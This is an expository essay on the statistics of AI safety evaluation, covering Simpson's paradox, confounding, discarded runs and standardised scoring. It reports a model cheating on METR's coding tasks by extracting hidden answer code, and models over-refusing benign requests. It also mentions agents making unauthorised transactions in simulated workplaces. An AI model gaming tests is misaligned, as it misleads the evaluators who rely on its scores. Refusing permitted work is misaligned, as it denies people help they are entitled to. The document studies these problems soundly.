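A model that never acted would have an unsafe rate of 0% in this test, so we need to know how Command R handles benign requests to judge whether its low rate reflects caution or inactivity. Gupta and colleagues measured this in another experiment, again before intervening. They treat a tool call on a benign request as a completed task because their tool prompts usually name the tool to use, although the model can still make the wrong call.

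| Model | Calls a tool, harmful requests | Calls a tool, benign requests | Refuses benign requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R 7B | 12% | 42% | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15% | 39% | 22% |
| Mistral-7B | 39% | 51% | 3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61% | 66% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 77% | 93% | 3% |

Command R made no tool call on 58% of the benign requests but refused only 3% of them, so most of the missing calls were not refusals. Gemma called tools about as rarely but refused far more often, which looks more like excessive caution than inactivity.

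However, inactivity alone would lower the call rate equally for both kinds of request, and Command R calls tools more than three times as often on benign requests as on harmful ones. Qwen's two rates are nearly the same. A rough calculation can split the gap between the models' unsafe rates, which were 12% for Command R and 54% for Qwen. If Command R called tools on harmful requests 92% as often as on benign ones, as Qwen does, it would call them on about 39% of harmful requests. In this experiment, 96% of its calls on harmful requests were unsafe, so its unsafe rate would be about 37%. On this estimate, about 17 of the 42 points between the models come from Command R calling tools less often in general, and about 25 come from it calling them even less often when the request is harmful. The split is only approximate because the extra calls might have been less dangerous than the ones it did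 make.

The distinction matters when a developer tries to make a model safer. Gupta and colleagues strengthened the internal signal associated with refusal by adding a fixed pattern to the model's activations. A mild intervention cut Mistral's unsafe rate from 27% to 17% and left its calls on benign requests almost unchanged, at 52%. A stronger one cut the unsafe rate to 1%, but calls on benign requests fell to 5%. Any ranking by unsafe rate would put the stronger intervention first, although the model had almost stopped using its tools.

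### Mediators and the Berkeley admissions

Tool calls and actual conversation length are both mediators. The best-known reversal through a mediator comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell examined 12,763 applications and found that Berkeley admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women. If the overall admission rates had been equal, Berkeley would have admitted 277 more women.

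Departments made the admissions decisions, so the researchers looked for the ones responsible. Of the 85 departments they could test, four admitted significantly fewer women than expected, a shortfall of 26 women in all. Six admitted significantly fewer men, a shortfall of 64. In total, Berkeley admitted 60 more women than it would have if each department had admitted women at its own overall rate.

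Women applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. They made up almost two thirds of the applicants to English and 2% of those to mechanical engineering. In the six largest departments combined, 45% of men and 30% of women got in. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998) used the same department weights for both sexes and got standardised rates of 39% for men and 43% for women.

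The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) treats choice of department as a mediator, because an applicant's sex may influence the choice and the choice affects the chance of admission. This gives two causal paths from sex to admission, one direct and one through the department. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) explains that the overall admission rates reflect both paths, while the rates within departments reflect only the direct one.

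Which comparison to use depends on the complaint. Someone who suspects the admissions committees of favouring men needs the direct path, since the committees did not choose where people applied. But the outcome can still be unfair even if the committees are fair. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) points out that Bickel and colleagues concluded that women were "shunted by their socialisation and education" towards crowded and poorly funded fields, which people often leave out when they use the article to illustrate Simpson's paradox.

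At Berkeley, the applicant chose the department and a committee made the decision, so it makes sense to judge the committee only on that decision. The comparison with AI models fails when a model keeps a hostile conversation going and then gives in, because the model is responsible for both steps. So a buyer who wants to know how much harm the model will do needs the overall rate.

Even the direct path is hard to measure. Bickel and colleagues had to assume that men and women applying to the same field were equally well qualified. If a department's reputation put off all but the strongest women, its female applicants would be better qualified than its male ones, and equal admission rates would hide discrimination against them. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) drops the usual assumption that no unrecorded factor affects both the choice of department and the admission decision.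 Attackers' skill is such a factor in the hostile-user example, since it affects both how long a conversation lasts and whether it turns unsafe.

### The low birth-weight paradox

Epidemiologists found the same problem in a puzzle about smoking in pregnancy, which *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality* traces to Yerushalmy's comparison of smokers' and non-smokers' newborns. Smokers' babies were more likely to die overall, but among babies of low birth weight they were less likely to die. Above about 3,000 grams, they were again more likely to die. Later researchers found similar crossovers between twins and single babies, and between the babies of older and younger mothers.

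*The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* quotes the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele's explanation of why smoking can appear to protect small babies. A baby can be small because its mother smoked, or for other reasons such as malnutrition or a birth defect. Smoking is the likely reason if the mother smoked, but if she did not, the cause must be something else, which is often far more dangerous. Comparing small babies therefore means comparing many otherwise healthy babies of smokers with non-smokers' babies who have more serious problems.

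In the hostile-user example, B corresponds to smoking. B makes long conversations common, so many of its long conversations are with fairly easy users. A long conversation with A usually has another cause, a skilled attacker. In both cases the comparison holds a collider fixed. Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2024), in *Collider stratification bias II*, stress that the resulting association does not describe a causal effect in any population, including the one that supplied the data. The claim that B is safer in long conversations would therefore not be useful even to a buyer whose users all have long conversations.

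Even specialists can easily make this mistake. *Conditioning on intermediates in perinatal epidemiology* (VanderWeele, Mumford and Schisterman, 2012) says that researchers in the field commonly calculate separate associations for each birth weight or length of pregnancy, despite criticism of the practice.

Leaving cases out can bias a comparison, just as splitting them into groups can. *Bias in the association between advanced maternal age and stillbirth* examines studies that include only pregnancies lasting at least 20 weeks. Older mothers lose more pregnancies before then, and some unrecorded conditions raise the risk of both early loss and stillbirth. If older mothers' highest-risk pregnancies tend to end early, age can look less dangerous than it is among the pregnancies that remain. An AI tester who studies only conversations that reach turn 20 makes the same kind of selection.

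### Runs that testers discard

Testers also select cases when they discard runs that went wrong. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, had to decide whether to discard such runs when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

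The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The estimated time horizon depends heavily on how those runs are scored:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
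|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the runs in which a model cheats gives its honest ability only if it could have solved those tasks at the same rate as the others. Suppose a model attempts 100 long tasks, solves 20 honestly, fails 30 honestly and cheats on 50. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 40% (20 of 50) if the cheating runs are discarded. If the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, its honest ability is closer to 20%. If it cheats to save effort on tasks it could have solved, its honest ability may be well above 40%.

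Discarding the runs also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust, but it says that OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend suggest a model not far beyond the state of the art. This makes the two higher figures hard to believe as measures of ability.

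The choice also affects how the model compares with others. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours is roughly the same as the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Someone who used the 71-hour estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol but kept the usual method for Opus would conclude that OpenAI's model could handle tasks about six times as long.

Counting cheating as failure keeps all of every model's runs, so models are compared on the same tasks. The resulting score usefully measures how often a model finishes the work in a permitted way, though it may understate what the model could do if it tried honestly. Discarding runs with cheating is even worse for a safety score, because cheating is one of the behaviours the score should count. A model that cheated on half its tasks would be scored only on the other half and would appear never to cheat.

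METR adds that the task's wording and the scaffold's prompts can influence how often a model cheats. The tester assigns both contexts, and could vary them and compare the cheating rates directly.

Discarding a run is harmless when the reason has nothing to do with the model or the case, such as a power cut that stops a random tenth of all runs. Many technical failures do depend on the model or the case. For example, a model that writes more will exceed its maximum text length more often, mostly on long tasks. The unreadable answers in Gringras's study raise the same problem, since they were far more common when Opus worked through map-reduce.

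## Reporting scores by context and for a stated mix

A tester can prevent most of the errors described so far by settling the contexts before running any model and publishing the counts for each one. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the contexts and write down the rule that sorts cases into them. Use assigned contexts, such as the planned number of turns, because a model's own behaviour can change a realised one.
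2. Run every model on the same cases and count every run. Decide beforehand how to score crashes and unreadable answers.
3. Publish the number of cases and the number of unsafe results for every model in every context. Rates alone do not tell a reader how uncertain they are.
4. State one or more context mixes and where they came from, such as a customer's records or a plain assumption.
5. Multiply each within-context rate by that context's share of the stated mix, and add the products. Use the same shares for every model.

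The number of contexts has to stay small. Five conditions with three levels each make 243 combinations, and 100 cases in each would take 24,300 runs per model. A more practical design varies the two or three conditions that mattered most in earlier tests and holds the rest fixed.

For models A and B from the arithmetic section, with 80% short conversations, the last step gives 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8% for A and 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4.0% for B.

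| Stated mix | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% short, 20% long | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| Half short, half long | 5.5% | 7.0% |
| 20% short, 80% long | 8.2% | 10.0% |

A is safer than B in every row. Its pooled score was worse (6.4% against 3.0%) because 60% of its conversations were long, compared with 10% of B's. Standardising corrects only for the contexts in the table, so every model still needs to be run on the same cases.

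### Splitting a gap into behaviour and mix

Readers often see two pooled scores from different tests and want to know how much of the gap comes from the mixes. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for this in 1955, for comparing rates in two populations. It divides the gap into two parts:

- Behaviour: for each context, take A's rate minus B's and multiply it by the average of the two models' shares of that context.
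- Mix: for each context, take A's share minus B's and multiply it by the average of the two models' rates.

The two parts always add up to the pooled gap. For A and B, the steps are as follows, with the products in percentage points:

| | Short | Long | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share | 65% | 35% | |
| A's rate minus B's | −1 | −2 | |
| Behaviour (product) | −0.65 | −0.70 | −1.35 |
| A's share minus B's | −50% | +50% | |
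| Average rate | 1.5% | 11% | |
| Mix (product) | −0.75 | +5.50 | +4.75 |

A's pooled rate is 3.4 points higher than B's. A's safer behaviour reduces the difference by 1.35 points, and its larger share of long conversations increases it by 4.75.

Kitagawa's averaging is a convention. Comparing the models on A's mix gives −1.6 for behaviour and +5.0 for the mix, while comparing them on B's gives −1.1 and +4.5. Kitagawa's figures are halfway between. An analyst can make the behaviour part look larger by reporting only the first version, or smaller by reporting only the second, so it helps to check which version a report uses.

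The method can also compare one model across two months. If the model's unsafe rate has risen, the company can find out whether the model got worse within each context or customers started using it for harder work. But if the model itself changed the mix, for example by dragging out its conversations, the part of the rise due to the mix should still be attributed to the model.

### Choosing a summary

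The right summary depends on who is deciding and what they know. The table shows the results of applying four rules to A and B and to the earlier models C (2% unsafe in short conversations, 20% in long ones) and D (5% and 10%).

| Summary | A and B | C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised score, 80% short | A, 2.8% against 4.0% | C, 5.6% against 6.0% |
| Worst context | A, 10% against 12% | D, 10% against 20% |
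| Flip point | None, A is always ahead | D is ahead above 23% long |
| Rank only if one model wins everywhere | A above B | No ranking |

A standardised score suits a buyer who knows roughly how people will use the model and cares about the total number of unsafe results. It also answers the objection that decisions need one number, because a company choosing one model to deploy or a committee deciding whether to approve a release can use a single score whose weights are stated. If some failures are much worse than others, the weights can include severity as well as frequency.

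The worst context matters most when an attacker can choose the context. An attacker who learns that a model fails more often in long conversations will use long conversations, even if they are rare in ordinary use. Reporting the worst context also suits a regulator who wants to set a ceiling that no context may exceed. Its weakness is that chance inflates the highest of several measured rates. If a model's true failure rate is 5% in each of ten contexts, and the tester runs 100 cases in each, the worst measured rate will be about 8.6% on average. A model tested in more contexts therefore tends to look worse.

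A flip point helps a buyer who is choosing between two options and has only a rough idea of the mix. A buyer who expects 5% to 10% of conversations to be long can choose C without a better estimate.

People use a public leaderboard for many different purposes, so it should rank one model above another only if the first scores higher in every context. This leaves many pairs unranked, which can frustrate readers who want a single winner. A leaderboard can instead let readers choose how much weight each context gets. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface for this, built using 135,634 votes from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two models. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI development. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. The votes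 measure which answer people liked rather than safety, but a safety leaderboard could offer the same controls.

### Uncertainty in each context

Standardising can make a score less precise. On the half-and-half mix, A leads B by 1.5 points, but the standard error of that lead is about 1.8 points. B's 100 long conversations contribute 84% of the variance, because a small group now has half the weight. The tester should use the next runs to add long conversations for B, since more short ones would barely narrow the interval.

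#### Paired comparisons

When two models run on the same cases, the tester can compare them case by case. Suppose that, in 1,000 shared long conversations, both models are unsafe in 60, only A in another 40, and only B in another 60. The unsafe rates are then 10% for A and 12% for B. If the tester treats the two sets of results as unrelated, the gap is 1.4 standard errors. McNemar's test uses only the 100 conversations where the models differ and divides the gap between the two counts by the square root of their sum: (60 − 40) / √100 = 2.0. Leaving out the conversations where both models are unsafe removes noise, because those cases give no evidence about which model is safer.

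Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of shared cases that a comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap at the 5% significance level, a tester needs

N = 7.85 × (variance of the case-by-case difference) / gap²

For rates of 10% and 12%, a paired test needs about 3,800 cases if the models' failures are unrelated, and about 1,900 if the correlation between them is 0.5. Across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard of general ability, pairing typically cut the required number of cases by about half. Kotawala also warns that many common sample-size calculators give the number for each of two separate groups, and that adjusting that number for the correlation produces about half the cases a paired test needs.

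Even large benchmarks can be too small to rank models reliably. On MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 12,032 questions, Kotawala found that 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten fell short of this standard. The test is too small to separate those models reliably, though they may still differ. A single context within a safety evaluation usually has far fewer cases than that.

#### Cases that resemble each other

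These calculations assume that the cases are independent, but turns in the same conversation are not. If m turns come from each conversation and any two of them have correlation r, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With 20 conversations of 50 turns each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 5.9, so the 1,000 turns carry about as much information as 170 independent ones. Testers can allow for this by resampling whole conversations when they calculate an interval. Requests that share a template or a topic need the same treatment. When Kotawala allowed for similarity among questions on the same subject, the number of unresolved gaps on MMLU-Pro rose from 4 to 6.

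#### Many comparisons at once

Comparing every pair of five models in each of five contexts takes 50 tests. If all the models were equally safe, about two or three of these tests would still show a significant difference at the 5% level. A tester who reports whichever comparisons turn out significant should therefore use a stricter threshold. The claim that model A is safer than model B in every context does not need a stricter threshold, because it already requires a significant result in every context. However, a single context with few samples can be enough to leave that claim unproven.

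#### Partial pooling

Contexts with few test cases can produce extreme rates by chance. Partial pooling reduces this effect by moving each rate partway towards an average, and it moves the rates from small contexts furthest. Jung and colleagues used a common version called the Beta-Binomial model, which works like adding imaginary cases at the average rate. If the average is 5% and the tester adds 50 such cases, 3 unsafe results in 10 become 5.5 in 60, so the rate falls from 30% to 9.2%. With 300 unsafe results in 1,000, it falls only to 28.8%.

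The choice of average can change which model looks safer. Suppose the tester moves each model's rate towards that model's own pooled score, again with 50 imaginary cases. In long conversations, A's rate drops from 10% to 9.7% and B's from 12% to 9.0%, so B wrongly looks safer. This happens because each pooled score depends on that model's mix of contexts. Moving both rates towards the two models' combined rate in long conversations, 10.3%, gives 10.0% for A and 11.4% for B, which keeps the correct order. Partial pooling can also make a rare but dangerous context look ordinary, which is another reason to publish the raw counts beside the smoothed rates.

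### Contexts chosen after the results

If separating the contexts can overturn a ranking, someone who dislikes a ranking can go looking for contexts that overturn it. Percus and Percus (2018), in *The Inverse Simpson Paradox (How to win without overtly cheating)*, show how to do it. Suppose two models have pooled unsafe rates of 3% and 5%, and an analyst wants them to look equally safe. The analyst picks a rate below both, say 1%, and a rate above both, say 11%, and then divides each model's cases into an "easy" group with the first rate and a "hard" group with the second. The share of cases to label easy is

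(11 − pooled rate) / (11 − 1)

which is 80% for the first model and 60% for the second. Both models now have a rate of 1% in easy cases and 11% in hard ones. A slightly different division reverses the order in both groups. Whether the new gaps are statistically significant depends on the data. The analyst then only has to invent a plausible description of the two groups. Percus and Percus suggest choosing group rates that are not too extreme, so as not to arouse suspicion.

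The trick fails if both models ran on the same cases, unless the analyst labels the cases by something that happened during the run. Even with shared cases, though, an analyst can pick a single flattering context. If two models are equally safe and the analyst tries 20 unrelated contexts, there is about a 40% chance that the favoured model will be significantly ahead in at least one of them by the usual test. The analyst can also choose a convenient mix after seeing the results. Fixing the contexts and the main mix in advance, in a dated document, prevents both.

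Choosing to pool after the results are known can be just as misleading. Percus and Percus describe a manufacturer whose drug, Xinlay, failed to beat a placebo in either of two trials. Pooling the trials would have shown the drug ahead. The company asked a regulator to accept the pooled result, but the regulator's panel refused.

Searching for reversals can still be a legitimate way to find problems. *Can you Trust the Trend?* (Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman, 2018) describes a program that does this with data from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. For each pair of recorded variables, the program fits a trend between the first variable and the outcome, then fits it again within bands of the second. It flags the pair if the overall trend differs in direction from the average of the trends within the bands. It found a reversal that researchers already knew of and several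 new ones. The results depend on the width of the bands, because narrow bands hold too little data and wide ones still mix unlike cases. A tester could run a similar search on a finished evaluation, but should treat any reversal it finds as a hypothesis and test it on new cases before changing the ranking.

### Usage mixes that are private or change

Developers rarely publish how people use their models, and use changes from month to month, so any single mix of contexts may not match actual use. Pooling the test cases has the same problem, because the test set has a mix too. Publishing the rates by context lets a customer apply its own mix without disclosing it, and recalculate the score when that mix changes without running the models again. The rates may eventually go out of date, because next year's long conversations may contain different requests.

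A developer with access to real conversations does not have to write down a mix. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes cutting off de-identified conversations with an earlier model at a certain point and having the new model write the next reply. The share of these replies with a given fault is a forecast of how often that fault will occur after release. Because the sample comes from real use, each context is weighted roughly by how often it occurred there.

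The study covered four models and about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at any real usage data. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that when a fault's real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast got the direction right 92% of the time. Predicting the direction is easier than predicting the rate, but few other safety scores are checked against later use at all.

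The method is weaker for long conversations because the earlier model wrote all the previous replies. The simulation therefore does not show what happens when the new model's own replies accumulate or when the new model makes conversations longer. Outsiders also can't repeat the simulation because the conversations are private.

### One score, three scores or hundreds

Reporting scores by context could produce a table too long for most readers. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on how many scores are necessary. The researchers tested 192 models on up to eight safety benchmarks, with 5,255 questions in all.

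They first estimated one ability per model on each benchmark with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. The probability that a model with ability θ passes the question is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

An estimate of ability that accounts for which questions each model answered can put models that answered different subsets on the same scale. This also corrects for unequal mixes, but it assumes that a question is equally hard for all models of the same ability. The assumption fails for a model that is unusually weak in one context.

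The researchers then used factor analysis on the 134 models with complete data to look for a few underlying quantities that could explain how the eight abilities vary together. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

A single score fails most clearly on the first factor. Models that do well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test whether a model refuses harmful requests, tend to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether it answers harmless ones (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). Averaging the benchmarks would therefore cancel much of the difference between a strict model and a permissive one. Truthfulness is almost unrelated to refusal strictness (correlation 0.01).

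The results are also evidence against reporting hundreds of scores. Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have a correlation of 0.89, so SORRY-Bench adds little to HarmBench for ranking models. A report can merge the two scores if it gives them the same weights for every model. Three tests of 25 questions each were enough to recover the three factors.

The evidence for exactly three factors is weaker. One of the checks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran favoured two, and they collected only one reply to each prompt. The third factor comes mainly from AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two benchmarks in the set that score replies by matching fixed text, so it may partly reflect the scoring method. Tests with tools or long conversations might add further factors, since models' rankings changed a lot between such tests and ordinary chat in the studies described earlier.

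### Reporting by OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers now publish much of their safety testing by context, but they report counts and weights less consistently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports separate results for difficult chat requests, tasks with tools, users under 18 and attacks over several turns. In the multi-turn tests, the model succeeds only if it withstands every attempt in a series, a worst-case rule that suits a persistent attacker. OpenAI also warns repeatedly that error rates on its difficult test sets do not represent ordinary use. Readers therefore know the mix is unusual, but can't reweight the scores for a more typical mix.

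One table in the card shows what readers can miss without the weights. It covers tasks in simulated workplaces, where a model could do unintended damage in seven ways, such as making an unauthorised transaction or leaking data. OpenAI ran the models with and without a confirmation policy, an instruction on when to ask for the user's approval. The card gives an overall rate and a rate for each type of damage, but it doesn't give task counts or explain how the overall rate combines the types. The second and fourth rows below are plain averages of the seven published rates.

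| | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without policy, overall | 19.7% | 13.5% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Without policy, average of seven types | 10.7% | 7.6% | 11.0% | 1.8% |
| With policy, overall | 7.2% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| With policy, average of seven types | 3.4% | 2.4% | 4.0% | 1.5% |

Astra is at least as safe as every other model on all seven types, with and without the policy, so it stays first under any weights. Sol has a lower overall rate than Luna when fewer than about 53% of tasks have the policy, and a higher one above that share. Without the policy, their order also depends on the weights, because Luna is ahead in the plain average. All these gaps are smaller than one point, and without task counts nobody can tell whether any of them is real.

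The separate rates also show where Astra's advantage lies. With the policy, which is the default for users, Astra's overall rate is 2.7 points below Terra's. Almost all of that difference comes from unauthorised messages to outsiders (1.4% against 6.6%), and the two are within half a point of each other on each of the other six types. Judging by this test, a customer whose system can't send such messages would gain little from choosing Astra over Terra.

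For simulated mental-health conversations, OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies, not the share of conversations that stay safe throughout. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks and found about 53% fewer serious flags for Astra than for Sol on a matched set, but it notes that its staff's work differs from customers' use.

Anthropic also separates many of its results. A system card from June 2026 has separate sections for single requests, multi-turn tests, misuse of Anthropic's coding tool and misuse of computer control. Published margins of error can also help readers work out how an overall score was weighted. In Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.45% (± 0.46) of harmful requests in its standard mode and 99.06% (± 0.36) when it reasoned at length first. The overall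 figure is 98.76% (± 0.29), and both the rate and its margin match a standardised score that gives the two modes equal weight. A customer who uses only the standard mode should expect an unsafe rate of about 1.55% on requests like these, a quarter higher than the 1.24% that the overall figure implies.
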